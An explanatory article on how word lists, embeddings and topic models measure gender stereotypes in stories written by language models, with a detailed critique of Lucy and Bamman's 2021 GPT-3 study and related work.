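# Word lists and topic models for finding stereotypes in machine-written stories, and what they miss

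## Stereotypes in stories, and how software counts them

A large language model is a program that generates text using patterns extracted from an enormous body of human writing. When people ask one for a story, the program fills in most of the details, such as who the hero is, what the hero looks like, who gives the orders and who waits at home. A single story reveals little about the program's tendencies, since a boy may turn up as the astronaut by luck. Across ten thousand stories, luck mostly cancels out, so if the astronauts are still boys, the program tends to put boys in that role. Hardly anyone could read ten thousand stories with care, so researchers usually use software to analyze them. Often the software counts words from a prepared list or uses statistics to sort the words of the stories into themes.

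### What counts as a stereotype

Psychologists commonly define a stereotype as an overgeneralised belief about a social group, and *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) uses that definition. Research on generated text often adds a condition about power. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) count a trait as a stereotype when earlier work has documented a broad association between the trait and a group, and when that association supports existing social hierarchies.

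The condition about hierarchies excludes a lot. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) reviewed published collections of test sentences on stereotyping and found a pair that differed only in whether a racehorse was Scottish or American. People may hold beliefs about Scottish horses, but those beliefs don't put any group of people at a disadvantage.

A stereotype does not have to be an insult, so software that searches only for hostile language will miss the admiring ones. The strong Black woman who bears everything is an admiring portrayal, yet Cheng and colleagues cite research that links this ideal to psychological distress and poor health among Black women. They also argue that expecting resilience from a group makes the hardship behind it look normal. Praise can also single people out. A writer who calls women independent but never says so of men implies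 that independence in a woman is worth remarking on.

Somebody still has to decide which associations count as stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues rely on the existing social-science literature. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) don't label the associations themselves, because they expect their own cultural assumptions would affect the results. They ask a panel of human raters and, separately, the language models to judge instead. Neither choice is neutral, since the literature reflects the interests of past researchers, who in this field are mostly American, and a panel's ratings reflect the views of whoever signed up.

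A trope is a recurring character type or plot pattern, such as the woman who must be rescued. Cheng and colleagues discuss "tropicalism", which portrays Latin American people through brown skin, bright colours and rhythmic music. A trope can carry a stereotype without stating it. For example, a rescue story can show that its heroine is helpless through what happens to her, without using the word "helpless".

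### Why stories and not test sentences

Before researchers used stories to test models for stereotypes, they used a quicker method that is still common. They show the model a sentence with a gap, or two candidate sentences, and record which option it rates as more probable. One format that Blodgett and colleagues describe offers "girls" and "boys" as alternatives in a sentence saying that they are smart. Another follows "He is Arab" with two possible continuations, one saying that he is likely a terrorist and the other that he is likely a pacifist. StereoSet, a well-known collection of such items, reports the percentage of items on which the model rates the stereotyped option as more probable, and its makers regard 50 percent as ideal.

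That number is only as reliable as the test sentences used to calculate it. "Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon", by Blodgett and colleagues, takes its title from a StereoSet item labelled "race". The item opens with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon, then describes an exchange student who stars either in the art shows or in the football team. It is hard to say what a preference for either ending would reveal. For the paper, four researchers checked samples from four such collections, and the share of items free of such problems ranged from 0 to 58 percent.

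Better sentences could fix that, but they would not answer the objection that Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) raise in *Bias in Language Models*. They call these exercises "trick tests" because hardly anyone outside a laboratory asks a model to guess whether a generic girl or boy is better at mathematics. They ran three trick tests on seven models and compared the scores with three realistic tasks, one of which was to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to hold a given job. The model that scored as least biased on the trick tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased on the realistic tasks. Seven models is a small sample, and the comparison covered only gender and occupation. The results of the realistic tasks mostly did not agree with one another either, so a finding about bedtime stories may apply only to bedtime stories.

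Le Jeune and colleagues distinguish between recognising bias and generating it. A model can pick the unbiased answer on a multiple-choice test and still assign jobs by gender when it writes a story. The multiple-choice tests have also become too easy to separate good models from better ones. Le Jeune and colleagues cite a score of 99.7 percent on BBQ, a widely used test of this kind, for one version of Claude Opus, Anthropic's most capable model line at the time.

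A request for a story doesn't give the model a fixed set of answers to choose from. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) points out that a parent who types "Write a bedtime story for my daughter" has not said whether the child likes astronomy or animals. Changing "daughter" to "son" doesn't add that information, so if the stories change in a consistent direction, the change comes from the model. Stories also contain sequences of events, which single sentences mostly lack. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) observes that research on bias has dealt largely with words and images, such as the picture of a president as a white man. Because a story has no correct answer, researchers need some procedure for turning prose into numbers.

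### Counting words from a list

A word list, also called a lexicon or dictionary, is a set of words chosen in advance to represent a concept. A list for power might contain *strong*, *brave*, *command*, *lead* and *win*. Some researchers write their own lists, but many reuse lists that others compiled with the help of human annotators.

Software then searches the stories for the listed words, ignoring capitalization. It may search for the beginning of a word, so that *command* also matches "commanded" and "commanding", as well as "commandment" unless someone excludes it. The software also needs a rule for negation, because "not strong" contains "strong". Muthukumarana and colleagues drop a match when grammar or a nearby word shows that the word is negated, but they do not count it toward the opposite list.

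The software must then work out whom each word describes. The invented sentence "The brave princess took a lantern, and she led the villagers past a strong guard" has three words from the power list. One program works out that "she" refers to the princess, a step called coreference resolution. Another program, a parser, marks the grammatical links between words. It finds that "brave" modifies "princess", "she" is the subject of "led", and "strong" modifies "guard". So the princess gets two power words and the guard gets one. The pronoun also indicates the princess's gender. If a character has no pronouns, researchers use titles such as "Mrs" or the first name, which is a less reliable guide.

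It also matters who acts on whom. "The princess commanded the guard" and "The guard commanded the princess" contain the same words but opposite relations of power. To capture this difference, Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, whose project page is *Power and Agency in films*, had people rate some 2,000 verbs for the authority each implies between the one who acts and the one acted upon. Muthukumarana and colleagues instead ignore grammar and count listed words anywhere in the story, whoever they describe. This avoids parsing errors but changes the claim to one about the language of stories offered to daughters and sons, where a brave dragon counts as much as a brave heroine.

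Finally, researchers divide each count by the length of the text, because longer texts tend to have higher counts. This usually gives a rate per 1,000 words, which they compare between groups. The invented counts below are for 100 stories with a girl as the main character and 100 with a boy.

| Invented counts | Stories about girls | Stories about boys |
|---|---|---|
| Words in all | 50,000 | 40,000 |
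| Power words anywhere | 400 | 400 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 8 | 10 |
| Power words attached to the main character | 200 | 320 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 4 | 8 |

The raw totals are equal, but dividing by length gives a rate 25 percent higher in the stories about boys. (Some researchers take the logarithm of the ratio, here log(10/8) ≈ 0.22, so that zero means no difference and the sign shows which group has the higher rate.) Counting only the words attached to the main character makes the boys' rate twice the girls'.

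Suppose the parser attached 2,000 adjectives and verbs of every kind to the girls and 3,200 to the boys. Power words then make up a tenth of the words describing each group. Word for word, the stories portray the girls as no weaker than the boys, but they use fewer words to describe them. Both findings are true and might interest someone who studies stereotypes. Which one a study reports depends on what the researcher divides the word counts by.

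Researchers also test whether chance could easily have produced a gap as large as the one they observed. With tens of thousands of stories, even a tiny gap can pass that test, so they need to consider the size of the gap separately.

### Words that nobody put on the list

A fixed word list misses any relevant word its makers forgot. If it contains *brave* but not *valiant*, a heroine described as valiant scores nothing for it. Lucy and Bamman (2021) note in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* that one frequent verb, such as *want*, can also dominate a count, so they measure how close in meaning the words used about a character are to those on the list.

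Some software for finding stereotypes in stories uses word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, learned so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the idea with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word, but sees it described as sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach appears in similar contexts.

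Cosine similarity measures how alike two such lists of numbers are. One multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists, treating each list as an arrow in space:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …) / (|v| × |w|)

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using counts of how often a word occurs near *pie*, *data* and *computer*. *Information* has the counts (5, 3982, 3325), *digital* has (5, 1683, 1670) and *cherry* has (442, 8, 2). The cosine of *information* and *digital* is 0.996, and the cosine of *information* and *cherry* is 0.018. Embeddings used in practice have between 50 and 1,000 numbers per word, and nobody can say what each number stands for, but the calculation is the same.

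A researcher can now give *valiant* a high score for power because it lies close to *brave*. But opposites also appear in similar contexts. People write "a strong leader" and "a weak leader", so *strong* and *weak* tend to lie close together too, and a researcher who relies on a plain similarity score can mistake one for the other.

### Topic models

Lists and embeddings both require the researcher to name a concept before looking for it. With a topic model, the researcher can name concepts afterward, because the method finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each group a text contains.

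The software works from a bag of words, which is a text reduced to its word counts with the order discarded. "The knight rescued the princess" and "The princess rescued the knight" yield the same bag. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003), which introduced the standard topic model, justifies the simplification chiefly by the efficient computation it allows.

Their model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), starts from an imaginary recipe for producing texts. A topic is a probability distribution over words, meaning that it gives every word in the vocabulary a probability and these add up to one. Each story has its own mixture of topics. The recipe produces each word of a story by drawing a topic at random according to the story's mixture, then drawing a word at random according to that topic's probabilities. In the model's name, "latent" means that the mixtures are hidden,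 "Dirichlet" refers to the distribution they are drawn from, which is a distribution that produces other distributions, and "allocation" refers to assigning words to topics.

From the recipe it follows that the probability of meeting a given word in a given story is a sum over all the topics:

p(word | story) = Σ p(word | topic) × p(topic | story)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two topics. In topic A *mother* has a probability of 0.05 and *sword* one of 0.001. In topic B *mother* has 0.01 and *sword* 0.04. A story that is 70 percent topic A and 30 percent topic B then gives:

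- *mother*: 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.038
- *sword*: 0.001 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.0127

In 1,000 words, one would expect the word "mother" about 38 times and "sword" about 13 times. If the mixture is 20 percent A and 80 percent B, the expected counts are 18 for "mother" and 32 for "sword".

In real use, the software has only the word counts, and it searches for topics and mixtures that would make those counts likely. David Blei explains in a later essay, *Topic Modeling and Digital Humanities*, that the model favours both topics that concentrate on few words and stories that draw on few topics. The two conflict because narrower topics force each story to use more of them, so the result is a compromise.

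A researcher using LDA has to choose the number of topics and name each one. If the number rises from two to fifty, a broad topic about fighting may separate into soldiers and aircraft, and a gender difference that was visible in the broad topic may split or vanish. To name a topic, the researcher reads the most probable words the software prints for it and chooses a label, such as "family" for *mother, baby, home, sister*. Blei, Ng and Jordan make "no epistemological claims" for topics beyond their usefulness in describing which words go together.

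To look for stereotypes, researchers take each topic's average share in stories about women and subtract its average share in stories about men. If "family" averages 0.30 in stories about women and 0.22 in stories about men (these numbers are also invented), the gap is 0.08. Because each share describes a whole story, it doesn't show whether the heroine is raising the baby or has just left it with her husband.

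### Matched stories, coverage and validity

Matched stories are produced under the same conditions except for the gender or group that the researcher wants to compare. This keeps other differences in the prompts from skewing the comparison. For example, if a researcher asks a model to continue opening sentences from published novels, and the openings about women happen to be set in kitchens, their continuations will contain more cooking, whatever the model has learned about women.

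Muthukumarana and colleagues match stories by changing one word of the request, "daughter" or "son", while keeping the model, country and storyteller the same. Lucy and Bamman use opening sentences without gendered pronouns, generate several continuations of each, and pair a continuation in which the main character became "she" with one in which the same character became "he". Changing the request supports causal claims better, because the experimenter sets the gender. In Lucy and Bamman's method, the pronoun may first appear several sentences into the story, and an earlier event, such as a battle, could have made "he" more likely.

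Matching makes a comparison fair, but it does not improve what the software measures. Coverage is the share of the stereotypes in a set of stories that a method can detect. If careful readers found ten stereotypes in a batch and a word list could detect four of them, its coverage would be 40 percent. Calculating coverage exactly would require a complete inventory of the stereotypes in the stories, which nobody has. Even without one, we can identify some things a method must miss. For example, any method that works from a bag of words cannot tell who rescued whom.

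Validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after. Blodgett and colleagues distinguish the concept, such as stereotyping or power, from the procedure used to measure it, and ask whether the two match. A researcher who treats *strong* as a sign of power, for example, will also count strong tea. Adding words to a list can increase its coverage but reduce its validity. If *lead* is added to the power list, the software will count a heroine who leads the villagers, but also a dog's lead.

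## GPT-3 stories compared with novels

In June 2021 Lucy and Bamman, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented a short workshop paper on stories written by GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. They combined a topic model with word lists, compared the stories with published fiction, and matched some of the stories by gender. Newer models replaced GPT-3 long ago, so the findings are now historical, but researchers were still citing them in 2026.

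### An opening sentence instead of a request

The study used davinci, a version of GPT-3 that continued whatever text a user typed. It had no special training to follow instructions, so Lucy and Bamman gave it a sentence from a novel to continue instead of asking it for a story.

The sentences came from 402 contemporary books of fiction in English. These included bestsellers, Pulitzer Prize winners, books from the Black Book Interactive Project, a digital collection of work by Black authors, and English-language fiction from around the world. Software picked out 2,154 main characters, each with at least 50 mentions and in the top 2 percent of their book's characters by number of mentions. For each one, Lucy and Bamman randomly chose 10 sentences of narration that named the character, named nobody else and contained no "he" or "she".

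GPT-3 continued each of the 21,540 prompt sentences five times, producing 107,700 stories. The stories averaged about 1,500 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers set the "temperature" to 0.9, a high setting that makes a model choose less predictable words, because users often recommended it for creative writing.

As a control, they took the passage that follows each prompt sentence in the original book and cut it to the average length of the five generated stories. Each story and its matching excerpt start from the same character in the same situation, so if GPT-3 wrote more about war than the novelists did, it could not be because it was given more openings about soldiers.

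### Assigning a gender to each character

Characters in fiction rarely state their gender, so the researchers inferred it from pronouns. They labelled a character feminine if at least 75 percent of the pronouns the software linked to that character were "she" or "her", and masculine if at least 75 percent were "he" or "his". They pooled a character's pronouns across all the excerpts for the books, but labelled each GPT-3 story separately because the same name could belong to a man in one story and a woman in another.

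Of the 734,560 characters in the texts, 48.3 percent had no pronouns. The researchers looked for a title such as "Mrs" for these characters and, if there was none, checked the name against American birth records from 1990 to 2019. They counted a name as feminine if at least 90 percent of the babies given it were girls.

Both steps leave out some characters. The software that links pronouns to names makes mistakes, and Lucy and Bamman acknowledge that such software is prone to gender bias. They could not distinguish a character whose pronouns vary from one whose pronouns the software had mixed up. American birth records are also a poor guide to names from elsewhere. One of the prompts concerns Douloti, a character in *Imaginary Maps* by the Indian writer Mahasweta Devi, whose name is rare in the United States. If no pronoun or title indicates gender, a character like Douloti is placed in neither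 group. The losses are probably heaviest in the international fiction that made the collection varied.

These errors matter most for the count of masculine and feminine characters. By that count, GPT-3's stories and the book excerpts both had more masculine than feminine characters, and a feminine main character in the prompt narrowed the gap only slightly. Bad guesses about names can't fully explain the imbalance, because it remained when the researchers counted only characters with pronouns. The paper's other comparisons concern the main character from the prompt, and the researchers determined most of these characters' genders from pronouns.

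### One opening, two continuations

Devi's sentence reads, "Douloti understood some and didn't understand some." In one of GPT-3's continuations, Douloti is a man who does not care to understand, as long as he knows why his mother left. In another, Douloti is a woman who can tell that Nenn sympathizes with a person who has given up life. Sister Nenn goes on mending.

Lucy and Bamman randomly paired continuations of this kind to get 7,334 matched stories. They left out any story in which only the name indicated the main character's gender.

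However, the matched stories are an unusual sample, and make up only about 7 percent of all the stories. A prompt qualified only if GPT-3 made its character male in some continuations and female in others, which must have been rare for characters with names like Elizabeth or Richard. The pairs therefore mostly involve characters whose names gave the model a weak signal of gender.

### What the topics showed

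After removing the characters' names, the researchers trained a 50-topic model on the stories and excerpts together, counting single words and two-word phrases. In *Authorless Topic Models*, Thompson and Mimno explain why names need to be removed, using the example of *Harry*, *Ron* and *Hermione*. These names constantly occur together and hardly anywhere else, so they form an excellent topic by the model's criteria, but that topic only shows which books are about Harry Potter.

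For each topic t, Lucy and Bamman then subtracted its average share in stories with a masculine main character (M) from its average share in those with a feminine one (F):

ΔT(t) = P(t | F) − P(t | M)

A positive number means that the topic takes up more of the stories about women. The six topics with the largest differences were these:

| Topic | Some of its most probable words | All GPT-3 stories | Matched stories |
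|---|---|---|---|
| Life | really, time, want, going, feel | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Family | baby, little, sister, child, girl | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Appearance | woman, girl, black, hair, white | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Politics | people, country, government, president | −0.008 | −0.003 |
| War | men, war, soldiers, general, enemy | −0.008 | −0.006 |
| Machines | plane, time, air, ship, machine | −0.008 | −0.004 |

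With 50 topics, the average topic has a share of only 0.02, so the difference of 0.014 for family is larger than it looks. It means that stories about women have 14 more words from the family topic per thousand words analysed. The topic with the largest difference, "life", is hard to connect to any stereotype, since its words include *really*, *sure* and *things*.

Across the topics, the differences in the full set and in the matched set had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two sets of numbers rise and fall together in a perfectly straight line. Lucy and Bamman conclude that the differences persist when the prompts are identical. Their direction does persist, but the correlation doesn't show whether their size does, because it would stay the same if every number in one set were cut in half. The family difference did fall by half in the matched stories, and the politics difference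 fell from 0.008 to 0.003. Some of the original gap may have come from the novelists' sentences. The ambiguous names may also have weakened the effect of gender, and the paper offers no way to separate these explanations.

The correlation between GPT-3's stories and the novels was 0.84, so both associated women and men with roughly the same subjects. As with the matched stories, the correlation doesn't show whether the pattern was stronger or weaker in GPT-3's writing.

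The researchers also tested prompts that already contained a gendered topic, such as family or politics. They selected prompts in which the topic had a share above 0.15, which usually meant at least one word on that topic. GPT-3 kept to the family topic more when the main character was a woman, and to politics more when the main character was a man.

### Gender words inside the topics

The name "appearance" only partly fits its topic. The topic's ten most probable words include *hair*, *face*, *eyes*, *look* and *looked*, but also *woman*, *women* and *girl*.

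A story about a woman will probably use the word "woman" more often than a story about a man, regardless of plot. The software tends to assign each use to a topic in which the word is common, such as "appearance", which raises that topic's share of the story. The difference between the groups was 0.007, or seven words per thousand. Seven extra uses of "woman" or "girl" per thousand words could account for all of it, even if the stories never described anyone's looks.

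This makes the finding partly circular, because the researchers sorted the stories by gender and then found more gender words in one group. Matching the stories doesn't fix this, since matched stories differ in gender by design. The appearance difference shrank less than any other in the table when the researchers compared only matched stories. Gender words alone would produce that result, but so would a real tendency to describe women's looks.

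Other topics have the same weakness to different degrees. The family topic includes *sister*, *girl*, *mom* and *mama*, and the most probable word in the war topic is *men*. The listed words for politics and machines contain no gender words, so those topics give better evidence that GPT-3 associated their subjects with men.

Thompson and Mimno tackled a similar problem in collections of science fiction and court opinions, where between 30 and 50 percent of topics largely repeated which author or court had produced the text. Before training the model, they randomly deleted some uses of the words most closely tied to one source. The same could be done with gender: thin out "woman", "girl" and "men", train the model again and see how much of the difference is left. Lucy and Bamman removed only the names. (Whether a topic model would find similar topics if someone ran it again with other settings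 is a separate worry.)

*Black* and *white* are also among the ten words for appearance. They might describe hair, a dress or a person's race, and a bag of words cannot distinguish a black dress from a Black woman. Lucy and Bamman included Black authors and fiction from many countries but did not analyse race, so their results cannot show whether GPT-3 described Black women differently from white women. That would require comparing the two groups directly.

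### Word lists from amateur fiction

The second half of the study is about how the stories describe the main characters. The researchers chose three concepts from earlier work on stereotypes (appearance, intellect and power) and borrowed word lists for each.

Most of the lists came from *Shirtless and Dangerous*, in which Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016) studied 1.8 billion words of fiction on Wattpad, a website where amateurs publish stories. They took their categories from earlier research on film, television and social media. The categories for men included *dominant*, *violent* and *sexual*, and those for women included *submissive*, *domestic* and *beautiful*. They paid online workers to rate how strongly each of the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives in the stories related to each category. Three workers rated each word, and it went on a category's list if at least two of them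 called it related or strongly related. The lists cost $630 in total.

The words for intellect came from a tool described in *Empath* (Fast, Chen and Bernstein, 2016). The tool takes a few words from a researcher, adds words with similar embeddings, and has online workers remove the bad suggestions. Its embeddings also came from amateur fiction. In its makers' tests, its counts had an average correlation of 0.906 with those of LIWC, a word-counting program that psychologists have tested extensively.

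| Concept | Lists that Lucy and Bamman combined | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | *beautiful*, *sexual* | 201 |
| Intellect | Empath categories containing the word "intellectual" | 98 |
| Power, strong side | *strong*, *dominant* | 113 |
| Power, weak side | *weak*, *dependent*, *submissive*, *afraid* | 141 |

Some of these words fit their new labels badly. The Wattpad list for *sexual* contains "kiss" and "flirt", so a character who kisses someone moves closer to "appearance". The list for *dominant* includes "rich" and "royal", and the one for *weak* includes "sick" and "tired", so describing a character as sick would lower their measured power.

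In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on bias and found more serious problems. A list for domestic work contained "mom" and "mum", which builds gender into the measurement, just as *woman* does in the appearance topic. Empath's own list for ugliness contained "fat" and "wrinkled", so measurements made with it assume the prejudice that fat or wrinkled people are ugly. Seven of the 18 papers reused lists from earlier research, and Antoniak and Mimno warn that people often reuse lists without checking them.

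On Wattpad, the source of the lists, words for *beautiful* and *sexual* were slightly more common for men than for women. This supports Lucy and Bamman's case, because it means the appearance list does not automatically give women a higher score.

### Measuring power without counting

To avoid the weaknesses of plain counting, Lucy and Bamman trained 100-dimensional word embeddings on the stories and novels. They then used a parser to collect the adjectives that modified each main character and the verbs that had the character as their subject, leaving out the prompt. For appearance and intellect, they scored each collected word by its average cosine similarity to all the words on that trait's list.

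Power needed a different method because opposites tend to have similar embeddings. The researchers used a formula from An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*. It averages the embeddings of the strong words, averages those of the weak words, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is an arrow pointing from weak to strong, which researchers call a semantic axis. A word's score is its cosine similarity to that arrow:

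S(x) = cos(x, mean of strong words − mean of weak words)

The subtraction helps because it removes what the strong and weak words have in common. Suppose, in an invented example with two numbers per word, that the strong words average (5, 2) and the weak words average (5, −1). The shared 5 reflects the similar contexts in which both appear. Subtracting the weak average from the strong one leaves (0, 3).

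| Invented word | Embedding | Similarity to the strong average | Score on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| valiant | (4, 2) | 0.997 | 0.45 |
| timid | (4, −1) | 0.81 | −0.24 |

By plain similarity, *timid* looks like a fairly powerful word. On the axis it falls on the weak side, as it should.

The axis's accuracy depends heavily on the words chosen for each end. An and colleagues tested how well the method ranked positive words above negative ones, where 100 is a perfect score and 50 is guessing. The pair *good* and *bad* scored 92.4, while *happy* and *evil* scored 67.2. Taking the ends from two ready-made lists gave 77.8 and 67.5, no better than the average simple pair. Lucy and Bamman also used ready-made lists, and they did not report testing their axis against human ratings of power. Later work such as *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024)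 uses human ratings to improve such axes.

Bamman and Lucy soon examined the method's weaknesses in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022). They built 723 axes from pairs of opposites and gave each a modest test. They removed one word from an end, rebuilt the axis, and checked whether the missing word was still closer to that end than to the other. With standard embeddings, which give a word the same numbers in every context, only 503 axes passed on average for both ends.

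They also found that health occupations scored close to *unhealthy*, presumably because doctors work around illness. Similar embeddings show that words appear in similar contexts, which isn't enough to show that a person has the trait. Likewise, if GPT-3 often put "pregnant" and "beautiful" near "she" in its stories, the two words would get similar embeddings, and a pregnant character could score higher for appearance even if the story never described her looks.

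### Appearance, intellect and power

Lucy and Bamman put the scores on a common scale and averaged them for each gender. In both the novels and GPT-3's stories, feminine characters scored higher for appearance and masculine characters scored higher for power. Both differences remained in the matched stories. The appearance result is more trustworthy here than in the topic analysis because the parser collected only adjectives and verbs, so the noun "woman" could not directly inflate the score.

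*Neutrality Bites* (2026) overstates the finding in saying that feminine characters were "primarily described by their appearance". The scores show only that the words used for women were closer to the appearance list than the words used for men. The stories might still use far more words about a woman's work than about her appearance.

Feminine characters usually had the highest intellect scores, contrary to the stereotype of the intelligent man, but in the matched stories the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that intellect may depend more on the rest of a story than on gender.

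The intellect scores call for caution because the intellect scale has no opposite, whereas the power scale includes weakness. *Ignorant* may well lie close to *intellectual*, in which case a story that calls a woman ignorant would raise her score. The score measures how much the description concerns the mind, whether or not it flatters the character. The appearance scale also lacks an opposite, but this does less harm because a description of a woman's ugliness is still about her looks.

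In *Brilliance Bias in GPT-3*, Shihadeh, Ackerman and colleagues (2022) reported what they called substantial evidence that the same davinci model treated brilliance as male. They gave it openings such as "Chloe is a genius", with 10 female and 10 male names, and collected 3,200 stories. They then compared the 30 adjectives and verbs most typical of each gender. "Won" and "wins" were on the men's list but not the women's, which included "loves" and "cares".

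Some of their evidence is less clear. "Knows" was typical of both genders, with scores of 2.78 for men and 2.27 for women. In stories from InstructGPT, a later version trained to follow instructions, "smart" leaned towards men, but "smartest" and "outsmart" leaned towards women. The two studies can still both be right, because a story may say a great deal about a woman's mind and still have a man win.

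Another of the paper's examples shows how scoring characters by adjectives and verbs can miss a stereotype. GPT-3 continued a sentence about Emma, a world-leading professor, by calling her one of the most accomplished women in Australian research. It then had her remind everyone that "gloating is unbecoming of a lady." "Accomplished" would raise Emma's score, and the remark about gloating would do little to lower it, because the stereotype is in what the sentence implies about women who succeed.

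### Powerful verbs in the prompt

Lucy and Bamman also asked whether a better opening could produce a stronger or more thoughtful character. They used the ratings collected for *Power and Agency in films* to select existing prompts in which the character was the subject of a verb that implies authority. They made a second selection using verbs of thinking, such as "interpret" and "critique", from Bloom's Taxonomy, which teachers use to classify what students learn to do.

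Prompts with thinking verbs led to stories with higher scores for intellect. Powerful verbs did not have a similar effect on power. Even when the prompt used a powerful verb, characters who were not masculine had less power on average than masculine characters had across all the prompts.

The researchers take this as a sign that differences in power may be hard to override. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single verb had to influence some 1,500 tokens of story. The researchers also picked out sentences that already contained a strong verb, rather than changing the verb in an otherwise identical sentence, and a novelist who writes that a woman "commands" someone may have put her in an unusual scene. A fairer test would swap a weak verb for a strong one in the same sentence and compare the resulting stories. Lucy and Bamman also call for more targeted prompts.

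### What the matched stories answer

In the matched stories, the openings were identical and contained no gendered pronouns. The stories with a "she" still had more about family, those with a "he" had more about war, and the men were portrayed as more powerful. So GPT-3 was not merely continuing the different sentences that novelists write about women and men.

The pairs therefore support the claim that the model associated women with families. To show that making a character a woman changes what happens to her, researchers need an experiment that sets the gender in advance, like the one Muthukumarana and colleagues ran five years later.

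The gender imbalance among characters has reversed in newer models. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten of these models to open a story about a character in each of 106 occupations. Most of the models made between 65 and just over 80 percent of the characters women, whereas GPT-2 XL, which predates GPT-3, had made 82 percent of them men. They suspect the reversal comes from the newer practice of training models to be helpful and harmless. But when they ranked the occupations by the share of characters who were women, the order still matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched the American workforce.

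## Scoring what a sentence implies about a character

Lucy and Bamman scored characters by the adjectives and verbs attached to them, so their method detected a stereotype only if it showed up in those words. In *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021) objected that stereotypes are often implied instead. "Women are weak" states a stereotype that "women cry" only suggests. In another of their examples, a man guides a woman into a parking space although she never asked for help. The scene implies that women can't park, but a list of insulting words wouldn't detect that.

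Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, measured how much a word list can miss. They had online workers label statements from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge contributed largely by web users, as prejudiced, favourable or neutral towards a group. A word list built from LIWC and Empath found only about a tenth of the statements labelled prejudiced. On a second collection, taken from websites, it found just over a quarter. The test used single statements rather than stories, but the coverage of word lists is rarely measured at all.

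Huang and colleagues therefore added a step before the word lists. A second program reads each sentence and suggests traits that a reader might infer about the main character. The researchers then score the inferred traits instead of the story's words.

### From a plate of spaghetti to a score

The stories came from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The researchers trained it further on ROCStories, a collection of 98,161 five-sentence stories about everyday events, and then gave it titles from a held-out part of the collection. GPT-2 wrote 9,796 stories, averaging 37 tokens each. The human-written stories with the same titles, used for comparison, averaged 44 tokens.

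In the paper's worked example, Tina makes spaghetti for her boyfriend. He eats the whole plate and says it is good. Then Tina tries it, finds it disgusting, and is touched that he pretended. Software links every "she" and "herself" to Tina, picks her as the protagonist because she is mentioned most often, and uses her pronouns to label her female. It then replaces the names, so the opening becomes "Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA."

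The anonymous sentence goes to COMeT, a language model trained to complete statements of everyday knowledge. The version used here learned from if-then statements that paid online workers wrote about what people intend, feel and are like. For the spaghetti sentence, it described the protagonist as "friendly", gave her motive as "to feed", and predicted that the other person would be grateful.

The researchers scored each inferred word x as Lucy and Bamman had scored the words on the page, by its average cosine similarity to the words a on a list L:

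S(x, L) = (1/|L|) × Σ cos(x, a)

They reused the word lists to score appearance and intellect, and the vector from weak words to strong ones to score power. They then took the median score for each gender.

### What the inferred traits showed

Women were the protagonists in 36 percent of the GPT-2 stories where the software could identify the protagonist's gender, compared with 42 percent of the human-written ones. The software could not identify the gender in another 4,099 GPT-2 stories, mostly because they were in the first person, so the method leaves out a large part of the output.

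Inferred traits for women were closer to the appearance list in both sets of stories, and the gap was wider in GPT-2's. Men scored higher for intellect in both sets. The researchers also plotted scores for power but drew no conclusion about them in the text. The intellect result contradicts Lucy and Bamman, who found that women usually scored higher. The two studies used different models and stories of very different lengths, and one scored inferred traits while the other scored the words on the page, so it is impossible to tell which difference was responsible.

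Huang and colleagues also scored the inferred feelings and motives. COMeT's answers suggested that female protagonists more often made other people feel good, and that male protagonists reacted more intensely to what others did. Women's motives had more to do with family, the body and sex, and men's with money, leisure, power and risk. Risk, death and anxiety were linked to gender in GPT-2's stories but not in the human-written ones. GPT-2 and the human writers were given the same titles, so riskier titles don't explain that difference. But Huang and colleagues did not match the stories about women with stories about men, and a title that suggests a football game may well lead to more male protagonists.

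### Does the extra step repair the method?

In the worked example, a woman cooks for her boyfriend, which is a familiar domestic stereotype, but COMeT's inference was "friendly", which has little to do with appearance, intellect or power. The portrayal score measures only how close COMeT's inferences are to those three concepts, however varied the inferences are, so the stereotype is lost. COMeT also processes one sentence at a time, so when the boyfriend says the food is good, its inferences cannot reflect the fact that he is lying. For the same reason, it cannot detect stereotypes conveyed by a whole plot.

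When names are removed, "he cried" and "she cried" both become "Protagonist cried", and COMeT gives the same answer to each. The method therefore detects a difference in crying only if women cry more often than men. It cannot detect whether readers see a crying woman as weak and a crying man as sensitive, even though this is close to the researchers' own example.

The researchers checked whether the anonymous sentences still revealed the protagonist's gender. A simple program that used only word counts guessed it correctly 57 percent of the time, which they took to mean that little information had leaked. A stronger program that used COMeT's inferences for a whole story was right 68 percent of the time, and they concluded that the bias was large enough to reveal gender.

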